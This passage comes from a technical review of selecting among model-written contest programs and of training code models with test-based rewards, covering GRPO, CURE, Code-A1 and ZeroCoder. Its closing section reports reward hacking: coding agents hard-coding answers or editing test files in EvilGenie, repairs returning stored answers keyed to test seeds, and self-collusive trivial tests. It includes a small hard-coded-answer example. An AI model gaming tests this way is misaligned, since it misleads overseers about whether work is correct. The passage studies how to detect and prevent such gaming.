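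Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing from the same programs.

| Method of selection | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common, input by input | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program represents each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
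| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Selecting by tournament scored almost 147 points more than choosing at random from the same programs. The result was just above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, but it comes from a single run, and another run might have fallen short.

Choosing the program with the longest reasoning worked poorly across all programs but well within a group, and using it to pick each group's representative added 40 points. All the programs in a group behave alike on the generated inputs, so the choice of representative mainly affects what the judging model reads. Choosing the longest reasoning may also favour programs that handle cases the inputs missed.

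With no limit on submissions, the 5,000 programs per subtask would have scored higher. Samadi and colleagues graph this score but don't give the number. The gap between it and GenCluster's score widened as the number of programs grew, as one would expect if correct programs become harder to find in a larger pool. GenCluster's own score still rose, from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000.

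The method takes a lot of compute. Writing the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the tournament used another 7.3 billion. Playing more than ten matches per group brought little further gain, which may reflect the model's limits as a judge. Samadi and colleagues warn that a program's style or length can bias the model's judgments.

### Why the largest groups were no guide

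AlphaCode started with the largest group, which helped a little on Codeforces problems. On the IOI problems, the same rule did no better than random choice. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since a vote can't work well when the model rarely writes a correct program.

The rule most likely failed because many of the wrong programs shared a mistake or used the same simple method that doesn't quite work. Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. If wrong programs failed in unrelated ways, as *CoSPlay*'s theorem assumes, 5,000 programs and 100 inputs should have given the rule a good chance on many subtasks.

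Slow programs may have added to the problem, since small inputs can't distinguish them from fast ones. GenCluster also seems to have lacked AlphaCode's strongest filter, which removed programs that failed the example tests. The paper only describes removing programs that don't compile or don't produce an output. Some of the largest groups could therefore have contained programs that a single example test would have ruled out.

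With more inputs, good and bad programs were less often in the same group, but there were also more groups, with fewer programs in each. A problem has 6.5 subtasks on average, and the 50 submissions have to cover all of them, which leaves only about eight for each. The tournament placed the best program's group in the top 50 for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but a program in 40th place may still never be submitted to the judge.

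The tournament can do better than counting because it uses different evidence. A group's size depends only on how often the model wrote a certain kind of program. A model comparing two programs may detect that one wrongly allows an empty block, even if that mistake is far more common than the correct version. Like AlphaCode 2's scoring model, it may also detect slow code, but it can misread the problem in the same way as the model that wrote the programs.

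### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

We can learn less about selection from the best contest results of 2025. OpenAI reported 533.29 points at that year's IOI, which would have placed sixth among the contestants. At the ICPC World Finals, its system solved all 12 problems and finished ahead of Google DeepMind's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). It had the same problem format and five-hour limit as the student teams. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal-level result. Samadi and colleagues note that both companies disclosed few details of their methods, so we can't tell how much of these scores came from writing better programs and how much from choosing among them.

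At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI agent beat 12 of the world's best programmers in an exhibition match. It solved all five algorithm problems in the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the humans solved (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). OpenAI sponsored the event (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). The agent had access to the official judge. AtCoder judges programs during the contest, with a penalty of five minutes (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, 2026), so a system can make a few wrong submissions and still do well.

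Nvidia has published much more about the system that outscored every contestant at the 2026 IOI. The human winner was Xu Qiwen of China with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia's live run used up to 760 of its GB300 chips and was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

The system followed the standard GenCorrect procedure for the first four rounds. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and chose ten of them using a method similar to GenCluster. The model wrote 50 generators and validators, and the system ran every program on 100 valid inputs. The model then wrote a scoring script based on the problem's subtasks, instead of holding a tournament, and the system submitted the ten highest-scoring programs.

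It isn't clear that this last step helped. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard procedure five times on the same problems, without the larger final round. The runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score of 535.4 was about 14 points above the average but within this range, so luck could explain the difference. The average was still above the best human score, so most of the result on these problems didn't depend on ranking a large pool with generated inputs. The system did still rely on choosing varied programs and on official scores after each round.

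### Does outside selection still matter?

Selection matters less as models improve, because more of their programs are correct. If 30% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, ten random submissions will include at least one correct program 97% of the time. If only 0.1% are correct, that chance falls to 1%. A contest system can therefore skip careful selection on most problems but still need it on the hardest ones. When only one submission is allowed, even a modest check still helps after most programs are correct. If 90% are correct, tests that accept every correct program and 4% of the wrong ones raise the chance of submitting a correct program from 90% to 99.6%.

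Better models can also do more of the checking themselves before answering, as o3 did. The selection step outside the model then has fewer wrong programs to remove, but those that remain contain errors that the model's own checks missed. Tests generated by the same model may miss them too.

Nvidia's preparations for the 2026 IOI show that generating many programs and selecting the good ones can still be worth a drop in the quality of each program. The company compressed its model to run 3.7 times as fast, but the average score for a single program on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. This makes sense only if the system can find the best programs among the extra ones, and at the IOI it had 50 official verdicts per problem to help it choose.

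## What happens when test verdicts are used as training rewards?

Test verdicts can also change the model itself, through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs for many problems, and training makes it more likely to write programs like those that passed. A wrong verdict can do more damage here than in selection or repair, because the model may apply what it learned to other problems.

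### From verdict to reward

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The training system runs each program on the problem's tests.
3. It gives each program a reward, such as +1 for passing every test and -1 otherwise.
4. It adjusts the model so that programs with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

The official judge would give the most reliable rewards, but training can involve hundreds of programs per problem. He et al. note that submitting them all would take far too long, so researchers use their own test suites.

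Many systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares programs written for the same problem. If $R_i$ is the reward of program $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the programs in the group. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

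Suppose the model in the running example writes four linear programs, three empty-block programs and one quadratic program. With rewards of +1 and -1, the advantages depend on the tests as follows.

| Tests | Linear | Empty-block | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| No list of only negative numbers | +0.38 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| No long list | +0.77 | -1.29 | +0.77 |
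| Wrongly expect 0 for [-5, -2] | -0.77 | +1.29 | -0.77 |
| Wrongly expect 7 for [1, -2, 3] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the tests contain no list of only negative numbers, the empty-block programs are false positives, and training encourages them as much as the linear programs. If the tests contain no long list, training also encourages the slow program. A wrong expected answer for [-5, -2] does the most harm, because training then penalizes every correct program and rewards programs that make the same mistake. In the last row, every program fails, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when every program passes.

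This last case could waste much of a training run. The CodeContests tests reject nearly every correct program on thousands of problems, so most groups of eight for those problems would have few or no passes.

Rare false positives also have a large effect. If one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size. On hard problems, that program is often wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for AtCoder problems. On the hardest ones, only 22% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 60% of those that passed HardTests.

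Some systems instead reward the share of tests that a program passes. This gives the model something to learn from when no program passes every test, but a wrong program can earn almost the full reward. An empty-block program that fails one test in ten would score 0.9.

### Do better tests train better models?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with the original CodeContests tests and, separately, with their own CodeContests+ tests. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning, then used a variant of GRPO with rewards of +1 and -1. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved with one program, averaged over 15 attempts.

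| Difficulty | CodeContests | CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Training with the new tests gave better results at every level, but the gains are small, and the comparison appears to rest on one training run per set.

The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the tests. Wang and colleagues write in one passage that both sets contained the same problems, and in another that the new set was limited to problems on which the new tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. If only the new set was filtered, the two training runs differed in their problems as well as their tests. If both sets used the filtered problems, the comparison favours the new tests by leaving out the problems on which they worked badly.

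In a cleaner comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO, changing only the tests between runs. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They then evaluated the models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 51.0% | 57.1% |
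| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 57.9% | 64.8% |

With one program per problem, training with HardTests improved the model by less than one percentage point, or about one problem. The difference is clearer with ten programs per problem, where the model solved 59 problems before training, 68 after training with HardTests, and 60 after training with TACO.

Better tests mattered less when He and colleagues used them to filter examples for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, write about 46,600 solutions, and about 13,000 passed HardTests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 25.2% of the problems after fine-tuning on the 13,000 and 32.9% after fine-tuning on all of them, including the wrong ones. Training on more problems evidently helped more than filtering the solutions.

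The results were mixed when Qwen3-4B learned from its own solutions. He and colleagues made three sets of about 5,000 solutions, one per problem.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failed HardTests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passed HardTests | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on the solutions that passed gave the best results of the three sets, but it still lowered pass@1. Training on the random set, which included correct solutions, gave a lower pass@1 than training on the failures, so differences of a point or two on these 105 problems probably mean little.

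Weak tests may do little harm on easy tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP's short Python problems in which leaky tests made only a 0.20-point difference on held-out problems. One possible reason is that a model writes fewer wrong programs for such problems, leaving fewer for the tests to reward by mistake.

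Training can also succeed with tests that are sometimes wrong. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented contest problems that had no official solutions. Stronger models wrote several solutions per problem, and the most common output for each input became the expected answer. Human reviewers checked 150 of the problems and judged 87.3% of these answers correct. After fine-tuning on solutions from the stronger models, X-Coder-14B solved 59.1% of the problems in a recent version of LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning, with the share of tests passed as the reward, raised this to 63.4%.

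### Training the test writer too

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as a model improves, because more of its programs pass. Several methods therefore train a coder, which writes programs, together with a tester, which writes tests. But both may learn the same mistake, or the tester may learn to write tests that any program passes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called CURE, in which one model plays both roles. For each problem, it writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The training problems also come with true tests, and a program's reward is the number of these it passes. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes them all, and uses these labels to reward the tester:

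- If every correct program passes a generated test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the true tests identify five correct programs and three empty-block programs.

| Generated test | Correct programs | Empty-block programs | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-5, -2], expects -2 | pass | fail | 3 |
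| [1, -2, 3], expects 3 | pass | pass | 0 |
| [-1], expects 0 | fail | pass | -3 |
| [-1], expects 7 | fail | fail | 0 |

A simpler reward would give 1 point to any test that all the correct programs pass. The first two tests would then get the same reward, although only one exposes an error.

CURE's reward comes from an analysis of when the program that passes the most generated tests is likely to be correct. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is right, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. If these events are independent, a correct program almost always beats a wrong one, given enough tests, as long as

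$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

is above zero. With $m$ tests, the chance is at least roughly $1-e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. In one experiment, training with CURE's reward gave a $p_{01}$ of 36.5% and a $p_{00}$ of 9.1%, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% for the simpler reward. If 70% of the tests were right in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.42 and 0.36, and the simpler reward would need about a third more tests for the same guarantee.

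The results for Qwen2.5-14B show large gains for the tester and smaller ones for the coder.

| Measure | CodeContests, before | CodeContests, after | Codeforces, before | Codeforces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that are right | 43.8% | 86.0% | 20.7% | 82.3% |
| Problems solved with one program | 25.6% | 32.1% | 7.3% | 12.1% |
| Problems solved by choosing among 16 programs with 16 tests | 33.4% | 44.4% | 12.5% | 25.9% |

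CURE needs no correct programs, but it still depends on true tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the related method UTRL also relies on reference programs during training. If none of CURE's true tests included a list of only negative numbers, the empty-block programs would count as correct, and the tester would earn no reward for exposing them.

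Wang, Yang and colleagues then used a trained 4-billion-parameter tester to supply all the rewards for another model. The gains were similar to those from true tests. This stage needed no true tests, but the tester had already learned from them.

*ATGen* (2025) trains only a test writer, which learns to find inputs that break a given program. Other systems can use its tests as rewards.

### Opposing rewards

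A tester can write better tests if it sees the program. But if the same model also wrote the program, seeing it lets the model earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests that the program passes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this "self-collusion" in *Code-A1* and avoid it by training separate models to write the programs and the tests. The coder earns more when its program passes, and the tester earns more when the program fails.

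A tester with only this reward could earn it by writing tests with wrong expected outputs, so Code-A1 checks every test against a reference solution. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that are valid, and half on how hard they are for the coder. If the tester gives 0 as the expected output for [-1] when the correct output is -1, it loses validity points, and Code-A1 corrects the output before running the coder's program, so the coder isn't graded against the wrong answer. Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, to keep old errors from returning.

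In an experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, rewarding the tester only for valid tests led to trivial tests, while rewarding it only for difficult tests made training unstable. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the coder's HumanEval+ score from 72.7% to 68.7%.

Code-A1 did slightly better overall than training on human-written tests. Averaged over three Python benchmarks, the smallest coder scored 57.0% with Code-A1 and 56.2% with human-written tests, while the 7-billion-parameter coder scored 70.7% and 70.4%. These benchmarks consist of single-function problems, so they don't show how well the method would work on contest problems.

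### Training without true tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the true tests. It runs a model's programs on tests the model wrote and uses a selection rule, such as CodeT or B4, to pick the programs that are probably correct. Those programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

In ZeroCoder, a test gets a reward of 1 if a randomly chosen program from the selected group passes it. It gets more for catching mutants, which are copies of that program with small errors added. The extra reward discourages tests that every program passes. ZeroCoder drops problems where the test results vary too little, since these would produce nearly equal rewards.

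Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in several ways and averaged its scores on four programming benchmarks, with APPS split into three levels of difficulty.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Coder only, fixed model-written tests | 31.1% |
| Coder only, new model-written tests at each step | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3% |
| ZeroCoder with B4, two settings | 36.3% and 39.8% |
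| ZeroCoder with B4 and ten labelled problems | 42.2% |

Training only the coder on model-written tests made it worse. Training both the coder and the tester helped, but the results depended on the selection rule and its settings. As the coder and tester changed, the rules sometimes picked more wrong programs than before, which Fan and colleagues call "selector drift". To correct for this, ZeroCoder tries 80 settings of B4 before each training step on ten problems with true tests and solutions, and keeps the setting that selects the most correct programs. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with true tests throughout.

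The mutants accounted for most of the gain. Without them, the version with ten labelled problems scored 35.3%, barely above the untrained model.

But mutants can't correct a mistake that the coder and tester share. If the selected program wrongly allows an empty block, its mutants are damaged copies of a wrong program. A test that expects 0 for [-5, -2] agrees with that program and may catch several of the mutants, so the tester earns a high reward for a wrong answer. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that "Agreement alone can preserve a shared misunderstanding". The ten labelled problems help ZeroCoder choose a better rule overall, but they don't show which of the other problems the model has misread.

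### Programs that exploit the tests

The empty-block program passes weak tests by accident. A model can also learn to write programs that target the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In the running example, the simplest such program would store the example answer:

```
if a == [1, -2, 3]:
    print(3)
```

This program prints nothing for any other list, so it earns no reward if the reward tests are kept out of the problem statement. If the reward tests also include the examples and the reward is the share of tests passed, the stored answers earn partial credit.

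Agents that can open files have more ways to cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where they could hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly cheated in some cases. A language model reviewing the results was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The experiment tested agents that were already trained, so it doesn't show what they would have learned if cheating had earned rewards during training.

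ImpossibleBench uses tests that no legitimate solution can pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) explains that any program that passes must have exploited the tests, so nobody has to judge whether it is a real solution.

The most direct evidence from training data comes from repairs to existing software, not from contests. Rajan examined 873 repairs from a set used to fine-tune an open coding agent. The set included only repairs that passed their tests. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and other model reviews gave estimates from 6.4% to 10.5%. One repair checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers. The same trick could work on a contest problem if training reused the same generated inputs.

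Stronger models find more of these weaknesses. For 49 tasks, Rajan showed two Claude models part of the correct repair and asked them to write wrong repairs that would pass the tests. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8% over three runs. A test suite that seems adequate for one model may therefore give unreliable rewards to that model's successor.

One remedy is to add a test for each exploit, but these tests can be wrong too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests a model wrote rejected the correct repair. A model acting as judge was also unreliable. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it decided that a test blocked an exploit and running the test could check this. Rajan therefore kept a test only if the correct repair passed it and the wrong one failed. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the agent's training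 data. The same check would work for contest problems that have a known correct program, but not for new problems without one.
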